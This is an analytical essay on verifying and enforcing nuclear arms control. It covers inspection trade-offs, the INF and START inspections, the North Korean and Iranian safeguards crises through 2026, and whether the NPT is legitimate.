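Coe and Vaynman assume that monitors never raise a false alarm. They say a small risk of false alarms would not change the results much, but a large risk would make a deal harder to sustain, because an honest state might be punished anyway. This risk matters for large reprocessing plants, whose nuclear material accounts almost never balance.

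A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the two limits can conflict. A state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 15 if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection reaches 10/(10 + 15), or 40 per cent. Suppose inspection also exposes the state's secrets, causing a loss of 20 times the detection probability. At 40 per cent, that loss is 8. A state that values the agreement at 6 refuses, because it can accept at most 30 per cent. A state that values it at 9 accepts up to 45 per cent, so any probability from 40 to 45 per cent would deter cheating and still be acceptable. The example leaves out the monitoring state's temptation to exploit what it learns, which sets the maximum in the full model.

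Harsher punishment would lower the minimum. If getting caught meant a loss of 30 instead of 15, a 25 per cent chance of detection would be enough. Inspection at that level would mean a loss of 5, so the reluctant state would agree too. Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs would shift the balance of power more if nobody was supposed to have any. The maximum is lower in secretive states and wherever inspectors would have to visit military bases.

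### Palaces and battleships

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to check that it had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes that no longer existed. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. They needed access to the palaces where he lived, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which both guarded him and was responsible for concealing the weapons. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Captured tapes record Iraqi officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign of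 hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman think that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. Their claim is too strong, since they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. The evidence better supports the narrower point that a government may obstruct inspectors even when it has no weapons to hide.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors and did not need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but they would notice a large one.

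Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspection could have helped, as the Allies had shown by closely supervising German disarmament after 1918. France wanted inspections for any general agreement on land and air forces. Britain refused, because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how low the stocks were. The United States similarly worried about letting Japan learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

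### Inspection between the superpowers

The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors since 1946, and American officials privately shared some of its fears. In a 1951 estimate quoted in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the CIA warned that freer inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". The United States still proposed inspections, sometimes only because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. Public offers are therefore poor evidence of what either government would have accepted.

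In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check. Neither government really wanted the inspections, and the talks failed. In 1972 the two countries reached the SALT I agreement, which froze missile launchers and needed no inspectors because satellites could now count silos and submarines. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could not count the missiles themselves. The Soviet Union had also largely caught up in numbers by 1972, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have left it behind.

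The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a better test, because both sides admitted inspectors. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles had mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". As agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American plants, including those working on stealth and radar. Critics called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

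The final treaty allowed close inspection of a small number of places. From July 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 inspectors lived outside each plant, and the monitoring could continue until 2001. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. To tell them apart, the Americans used an X-ray scanner called CargoScan, which measured the second stage inside the closed canister without revealing other details of the SS-25.

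Technology only partly explains the agreement. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, his government reassessed what inspectors would learn. In August 1986 the head of the Soviet General Staff objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the leaders expected inspection to embarrass the military but not to alter the balance of power. The most inspection a state will accept thus depends partly on who judges the risk. Vaynman's later book on this subject, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

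Under the strategic arms treaties, both countries accepted inspections at the bases of weapons they were keeping. START I, signed in 1991, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START, which replaced it in 2011, allowed 18 broader ones. Each side could conduct ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Inspectors checked what they saw against a database of the weapons' locations, numbers and technical characteristics, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes. Both countries used all 18 inspections in the first year and exchanged 1,800 notifications, the Air & Space Forces Association's *New START* reports. Inspectors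 could count the warheads on a missile, but covers hid the warheads' design.

### Since New START expired

New START inspections stopped in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* describes a US government assessment that Russia had probably not gone far over the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2024, but may have exceeded it for part of the year. Without inspections, the United States could not tell whether it had. Schneider (2026), an analyst at the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, suggests that Russia may have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western analysts estimate, but the government's assessment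 of deployed warheads does not support a difference that large.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By late September the Kremlin was saying that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

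On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Arms Control Association saw a possible change in China's position, because President Xi did not repeat that the other two must make deep cuts before China will negotiate, as it usually insists. No treaty currently limits American or Russian nuclear forces, and neither country inspects the other's.

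The trade-off does not explain this breakdown well, because both governments had accepted the inspections and carried them out for nine years. The inspections ended because of a pandemic, a war and a disagreement about what should come next. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) instead argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) finds that governments have also used arms talks to gain an advantage over rivals. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. But a rival has little reason to agree to give up its chance of catching up, so a government that wants superiority may have to pursue it through an arms race.

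Bringing in China could make the trade-off worse. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that monitoring is harder to combine with security when nuclear forces are small. A country with few missiles has more to lose if inspectors reveal where they are. China's arsenal is growing but is still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

### Do great powers give up only what they can replace?

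A further obstacle is that there is no clear precedent for major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Besides biological weapons, Emery-Xu and colleagues dismiss two apparent exceptions. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but the superpowers had largely given up on putting them there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew from it once the technology began to look viable.

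*International Control of Dangerous Technologies* understates how much inspection states have accepted under arms treaties. It says that the parties to START I and New START relied only on "national technical means", such as satellites, but inspectors visited missile bases under both treaties. It also says that great powers have not accepted monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's, which is hard to reconcile with the American inspectors who lived for years outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia.

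These corrections do not refute the claim about substitutes. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of effective missiles, but both countries could hit the same targets with longer-range missiles or with missiles launched from submarines or aircraft. The START treaties limited weapons that have no real substitute, but each country kept enough of them to destroy the other and could still design new ones.

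Large warships are the best counterexample. In 1922 battleships were the main measure of naval strength, and neither submarines nor aircraft could yet fully replace them. Britain, the United States and Japan limited them anyway, and the limits held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. This shows that great powers can limit a decisive weapon, but all three countries kept battle fleets, so it doesn't show that they will give one up.

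A ban on nuclear testing is closer to a limit on development. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, so they left those out of the agreement and kept using them to improve their weapons.

The claim therefore holds up fairly well for development, but partly because "substitute" is a loose term. Almost every weapon that a government has given up had at least a partial substitute. Also, very few technologies are as powerful as the ones Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind, and nuclear weapons may be the only clear example. The lack of a precedent is a good reason to expect difficulty, but weak evidence that such an agreement is impossible.

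### Ways to ease the trade-off

Managed access lets a host hide what inspectors do not need to see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. It must then help them settle their suspicions in some other way. Under START I, the host likewise did not have to open containers too small to hold a banned item, according to size criteria in an annex reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*.

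Suppose such measures cut the burden of inspection in the invented example from 20 to 12 times the detection probability. A 40 per cent chance of detection would then impose a burden of 4.8, so the state that values the agreement at 6 would accept it. But a cheating state could also use the covers and closed rooms to hide violations.

An agreement can also leave some sites out. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice because access could have helped the United States pick targets, and Iran might have refused the whole deal if it had included such access.

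An information barrier is a device that measures something secret but shows the inspector only the result, which for a warhead check might be a green or red light. The host must trust that the device records nothing else, and the inspector must trust that the host has not rigged it. CargoScan was an early, partial version, and Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that letting both sides study a device closely builds trust but may also show them how to tamper with it.

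A neutral inspectorate can also protect a state's secrets if it tells other governments only whether the state is complying. This works only if the state trusts the inspectors not to leak what they learn, and Iraq had good reason to distrust the inspectors sent there.

Governments can also reduce the need for intrusive inspection by limiting things that are large and easy to count. Plants that make fissile material are few and large, whereas the material could be turned into bombs at many military bases, so a ban on production needs less intrusive inspection than a ban on bomb-making. Governments can help by promising not to hide things from each other's satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the ABM Treaty. But the things that are easy to count may not matter most. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries then put several warheads on each missile.

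A limit that is easy to check may also be too broad. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to avoid having to distinguish military vehicles from the rest, but the cost to their economies would have been enormous. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) treat this as a general dilemma of dual-use technology. It also applies to proposals to limit AI by counting chips, because the same chips do a great deal of ordinary work.

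## What happens when a state breaks the rules?

IAEA inspectors can report a violation but cannot punish it. Governments decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach and how to respond, and they handled the two hardest cases very differently. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and tested a bomb. Iran stayed in the treaty, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

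### From a finding to sanctions

Inspectors report their findings to the IAEA's Director General, who passes them to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's Statute requires the Board to call for a remedy and report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board can also act when the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Otherwise, a state could avoid any finding by locking the inspectors out.

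No country has a veto on the Board, which can make a finding by a majority of those voting. But its members are governments, not judges. When South Korea admitted its unreported enrichment and plutonium experiments in 2004, the Board expressed concern but took no further action. The Statute also sets no deadline for a referral. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not refer it until September 2026. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the UK, France, Germany and the United States, called the referral a "mandatory action" that the Board had postponed to give Iran more chances.

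The Security Council can order all UN members to apply sanctions, and it can authorise force. Either decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, can therefore protect themselves and their allies. In 2011 the IAEA's Board referred Syria to the Council over the suspected reactor that Israel had bombed, but Russia and China were opposed and the Council did nothing. Permanent members can also weaken existing sanctions. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on breaches of the sanctions against North Korea.

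### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs suggested that two undeclared sites held waste from this work, and in February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

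The Board referred the case to the Security Council. China was unwilling to support sanctions, so the Council only called on North Korea to comply. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The following year it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of past production, and the American government considered bombing the site.

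Instead, the two countries signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed to watch them. In return, the United States and its partners would supply two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. North Korea did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until much of the work on the new reactors was complete.

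The freeze held for eight years. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that only one day of its earlier notice period remained. The Board referred the case to the Council again, but the Council still imposed no sanctions. It imposed them only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

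### How a member can prepare to leave

A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can lawfully build enrichment plants and stockpile uranium under safeguards, which is the slowest part of a bomb programme, and then give three months' notice of withdrawal, as Mohamed ElBaradei feared when he headed the IAEA. Its safeguards agreement lapses with its membership, but it keeps the plants, the material and the trained staff. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn highly enriched uranium into bomb parts within about three weeks, much less than the notice period.

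In 2009 the Security Council promised to take up any notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty without delay, and affirmed that a country remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. It also encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment from a customer that leaves. Losing these imports would do little to a country that makes its own centrifuges, and a permanent member could still veto any penalty the Council proposed for leaving.

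A government may not need to leave the treaty. One that could build a bomb within weeks already has some of the bargaining power of a nuclear state and can avoid the penalties for becoming one. Iran came close to this position while inspectors were measuring its uranium.

### Iran from 2002 to the nuclear deal

When Iranian exiles exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Iran had not necessarily broken any rule by building it. Under the reporting rule then in force for Iran, it had to describe a new plant only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors soon learned that Iran had also imported and processed uranium without reporting it, which was a clear breach.

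Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, suspended enrichment for a time, and applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 without ratifying it. The Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance and referred it to the Council in February 2006, after the negotiations had broken down. Iran then stopped applying the protocol.

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran, and Russia and China voted for all of them. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and banned trade that could help its nuclear and missile programmes. Iran refused and kept adding centrifuges, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000.

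Iran signed the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and run about 5,000 centrifuges. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Many of the limits would last 10 or 15 years. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol again and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops. In exchange, the other parties and the Security Council lifted their nuclear sanctions.

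The negotiators also got around the veto with a mechanism that became known as snapback. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia could normally block sanctions on Iran with its own veto, but under snapback it would need nine votes to keep them lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution.

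### How the deal came apart

The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its limits. President Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. The United States reimposed sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that traded with Iran. The deal provided snapback as a remedy against Iran but nothing comparable against the United States, so Iran's main recourse was to stop keeping its own commitments.

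Iran began exceeding the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in 2019. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* attributes the change to both the American withdrawal from the deal and Israeli attacks on Iranian scientists and facilities. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and giving early notice of new nuclear facilities, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges. Two months later it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to that level.

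On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because, since 2019, Iran had not credibly explained traces of processed uranium that inspectors had found at places it had never declared. The finding was not about Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent, which safeguards agreements do not forbid. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone missing. That day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June.

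Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the inspection never took place. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the time the attacks stopped two days later, the three enrichment plants known to be operating were badly damaged or destroyed. The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

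### Sanctions without a committee

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, two months before the procedure expired. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but only four Council members voted for it on 26 September and nine voted against, according to a United Nations record. Russia could not use its veto to stop the sanctions, because a delay required the Council's approval. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

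Snapback formally restored the sanctions, but it could not make the Council administer them. Russia maintains that the resolutions expired permanently, and according to a later United Nations transcript, it and China blocked the Council's programme of work for March 2026 over this dispute. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the sanctions committee had no chair or expert panel a year after its revival. Governments that accept the sanctions can apply them, but the Council has no working body to investigate those that do not.

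The Board's referral of Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 has run into the same obstacle. It passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, but Russia and China voted against it, and both can veto any new penalty. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the referral "an exercise in futility".

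### What inspectors can no longer see

On the eve of the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. Most of it was uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. The last column below continues the earlier example of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235. To reach 90 per cent uranium-235, a plant must remove about 992 of the other 993 atoms.

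| Enrichment level | Iran's stock as hexafluoride, 13 June 2025 | Atoms still to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 342 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 132 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 27 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 4 |

The 60 per cent material therefore needs very little further enrichment. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a working weapon.

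Inspectors had measured 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms themselves, and they estimated the rest from operating records. They normally aim to check such material every month, but by December 2026 they had not seen it for almost eighteen months. The agency and Western governments believed early in 2026 that most of the material was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Diplomats have said that much of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where satellite images showed regular traffic near an entrance in February.

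Satellites can show a damaged building or a truck, but not how much uranium is in a container. The IAEA therefore cannot say how large Iran's stockpile is, where it is, how many centrifuges Iran has or whether the country is enriching uranium. The agency also does not know where the fourth enrichment plant is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran says attackers hit it, but inspectors have no way to check.

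For a short time it looked as though inspections might resume. On 9 September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures covering every declared site. Iran admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites that autumn. But it cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, after the Board demanded full information about the uranium. In February 2026 it told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA replied that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

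### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, attended to advise on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. The new strikes damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

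A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 17 June the U.S. and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), the two sides would settle what to do with Iran's enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision, and the United States would lift its sanctions. They left enrichment itself for a final deal, due within 60 days. Fighting resumed before the end of June, and the deadline passed in August without a deal.

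In early December, the Strait of Hormuz was still closed and the American naval blockade of Iran was still in place. On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks could resume if the United States was serious, and called the June memorandum an "available basis" for them (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). Xinhua's Chinese service described a Qatari proposal under which the United States would end the blockade and release some frozen Iranian assets, and Iran would let inspectors into the bombed sites. Nuclear negotiations would follow. Iran was studying the text, and the White House had not commented.

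Western governments insist that safeguards are not negotiable, yet this plan would reward Iran for accepting inspections it is already obliged to allow. Inspectors see very little for now. According to Murphy, Grossi told the Board in November that they had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

### Did inspection fail, or enforcement?

The Iranian case can be read as a political failure that occurred even though inspection worked. Inspectors had routine access to Iran's declared enrichment programme for more than two decades. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* describes hundreds of inspections a year and more than 1,000 person-days of work. The IAEA reported the growth of the 60 per cent stockpile every quarter, so it was never a secret. Iran began to exceed the 2015 limits only after the United States had left the agreement.

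This is convincing for the declared plants, but less so for the rest of the programme. Inspectors never got a full account of Iran's older secret work, and after February 2021 they could not count new centrifuges. A small hidden plant could have been using some of those machines. No public evidence shows that this happened, but inspectors could no longer rule it out.

Others blame slow enforcement. About three and a half years passed between Iran's exposure and its first referral to the Security Council, and Iran kept enriching uranium through four years of Council resolutions. *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours pressure on Iran, credits the American and Israeli strikes with preventing an Iranian bomb. The strikes wrecked Iran's main enrichment plants, but the brief acknowledges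 that nobody knows whether the uranium survived. Nor had anyone shown that Iran had decided to build a weapon. It is therefore too early to say whether the strikes prevented a bomb, delayed one or gave Iran a stronger reason to want one.

Faster enforcement would also have needed a clear demand. Between 2006 and 2015 the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. The 2015 deal then allowed enrichment within limits, and in 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions while Iran was observing those limits. The prospect of sanctions relief gives a state little reason to comply if sanctions may return even when it does.

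A third view is that attacks on inspected sites give states a reason to be secretive. Iran had declared its plants and admitted inspectors, and its enemies bombed the plants. In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argues that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect. Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the attacks that nobody should attack a nuclear facility under any circumstances. The Stimson Center nevertheless describes the agency's failure to condemn the strikes as the "final straw" for Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the dispute continued at the conference, where Iran objected when negotiators dropped a passage condemning the attacks.

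An earlier warning came in 1981, when Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq then put far more people and money into the secret programme that inspectors discovered after the Gulf War. Iraq might have expanded the programme anyway, but after the attack it had an obvious reason not to rely on another declared reactor.

Iran's plants were first exposed while it was still keeping them secret, though. Exiles revealed Natanz, and Western intelligence agencies found the underground plant at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. Iran also has its own reasons for keeping inspectors out now, since uncertainty about the uranium gives it something to bargain with. The IAEA says no technical or safety problem currently prevents a visit.

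Even so, the strikes have left the other governments with a worse choice. Before June 2025 they knew almost exactly how much uranium enriched to 60 per cent Iran had. Now they must decide whether to attack again or trust a settlement without knowing whether the material is still there. Governments elsewhere may also notice that North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb, has not suffered such an attack, and they may be tempted to conclude that nuclear weapons would protect them too. The bomb does not fully explain the difference, however, because North Korea could already shell Seoul before it had nuclear weapons.

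### Would an international owner have done better?

Under an international monopoly of the kind proposed in 1946, the discovery of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz would have been enough to establish a violation. Governments would not have needed three years to decide whether Iran had broken its reporting rules, and Iran could not have claimed a right to enrich. Iran also could not lawfully have accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent unless the international owner had chosen to produce it.

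An international body that owned a plant inside Iran would still have depended on the Iranian government's consent. If Iran had seized the plant, the staff could have reported it within hours but could not have taken it back. The same powers would have had to respond, and they could have disagreed about sanctions or force as they do now. Abolishing the veto, as Baruch wanted in 1946, would not have obliged Russia or China to help. The international staff might have left once bombing began, as the IAEA's inspectors did, and Iran would then have had sole control of the plant and the uranium.

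Bushehr gives a small indication of what foreign involvement can achieve. Russia built the power station and supplies its fuel, and FDD says inspections continue there at Russia's insistence. Iran has reason to listen because it depends on Russia for fuel and for protection in the Security Council. Iran also has less to hide at Bushehr than at an enrichment plant. Russia's presence did not keep the war away from the site.

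The 1946 consultants proposed spreading the international plants among the main powers in case a state seized some of them. This might have balanced the United States and the Soviet Union, but it would offer little protection to the Gulf Arab states, which have no enrichment plants, unless a stronger country was willing to act for them.

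## Can a regime that gives states unequal rights be legitimate?

The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons that its other members renounce, yet it depends on those other members to admit inspectors, police their own exporters and apply sanctions to countries that may have done them no harm. A government that thinks the treaty mainly protects the five has less reason to do these things willingly.

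*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. People can believe for years that an unfair institution has this right, or doubt that a fair one does.

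Buchanan and Keohane also distinguish legitimacy from justice. Governments disagree about what justice requires, so if each supported only the institutions it considered fully just, few institutions would have enough support to function. A treaty with unequal terms could therefore be legitimate if it met a standard lower than full justice, and there are several candidates for that standard.

### Consent, votes and results

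The simplest test is whether states agreed to the rules, and the NPT passes it easily. Every member chose to join, the treaty does not bind the few countries that refused, and any member can leave on three months' notice. Governments knew when they joined that the treaty recognized five nuclear powers and set no deadline for disarmament.

Buchanan and Keohane do not think state consent is enough to make an international body legitimate. Many governments rule without their own people's agreement, so they have no authority to pass on to such a body. Weak states may also be unable to refuse without serious harm. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Trade Organization, which a poor country can hardly stay out of if it wants to trade. The NPT has a milder version of this problem, because since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of the main exporters, has generally refused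 to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states that do not accept full safeguards.

A second test is whether states have a fair say in decisions. The United States and the Soviet Union supplied the main draft of the NPT, although other countries won the articles on peaceful energy and disarmament. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes a French note from the time complaining that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries". France had the bomb and would be one of the five states the treaty favored, but it did not join until 1992.

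All members now have an equal voice at the review conferences, which normally meet every five years and decide by consensus. Their power is much less equal elsewhere, because each of the five can block an amendment to the treaty and has a veto in the Security Council, which decides on sanctions.

A fully democratic body would give every person an equal say. Giving every country one vote would not achieve this either, because China would have the same vote as Nauru despite its far larger population. Buchanan and Keohane think a fully democratic body is not possible for now, because there is no worldwide political community to debate the decisions and many of the states that would have to organise the voting are undemocratic.

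The NPT looks better when judged by its results. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, notes that eight countries had a nuclear device in 1986 and that only nine do today. The treaty probably helped, mainly by reassuring countries that their neighbours were not building weapons. But good results are not enough to make a regime legitimate. If one power disarmed all the others by force, the risk of nuclear war might fall even further, but few governments would accept that power's right to rule them.

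### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane combine parts of these tests in what they call the Complex Standard. A global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, though a few may stay out. It should also meet three further conditions:

- it does not persist in violating basic human rights
- it provides benefits that states could not get without it, and no feasible alternative would do much better
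- its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and stated goals, which they call integrity

These conditions are weighed together, so an institution that falls short on one may still be legitimate if the benefits are large and the alternatives are bad. Outsiders also need enough information to judge the institution's performance and challenge its goals. Buchanan and Keohane stress that accountability to somebody is not enough. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable to its largest donors, but this gave the people affected by its loans little protection.

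Buchanan and Keohane developed the standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the Security Council, but it can be applied to the NPT. Nearly all democracies belong to the treaty; India and Israel are the main exceptions. The treaty does not require anyone to violate human rights, though whether a government may threaten whole cities is a separate moral question. Its benefits also compare well with those of having no treaty.

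The regime is weakest on integrity. The five nuclear-weapon states have promised to pursue disarmament, and Nye puts the world's nuclear warheads at about 13,000, down from some 50,000 at the Cold War peak. But most of those cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow that have now lapsed. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, says none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament duty. He runs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, but evidence against his judgment is hard to find in a year when no two nuclear powers are negotiating limits.

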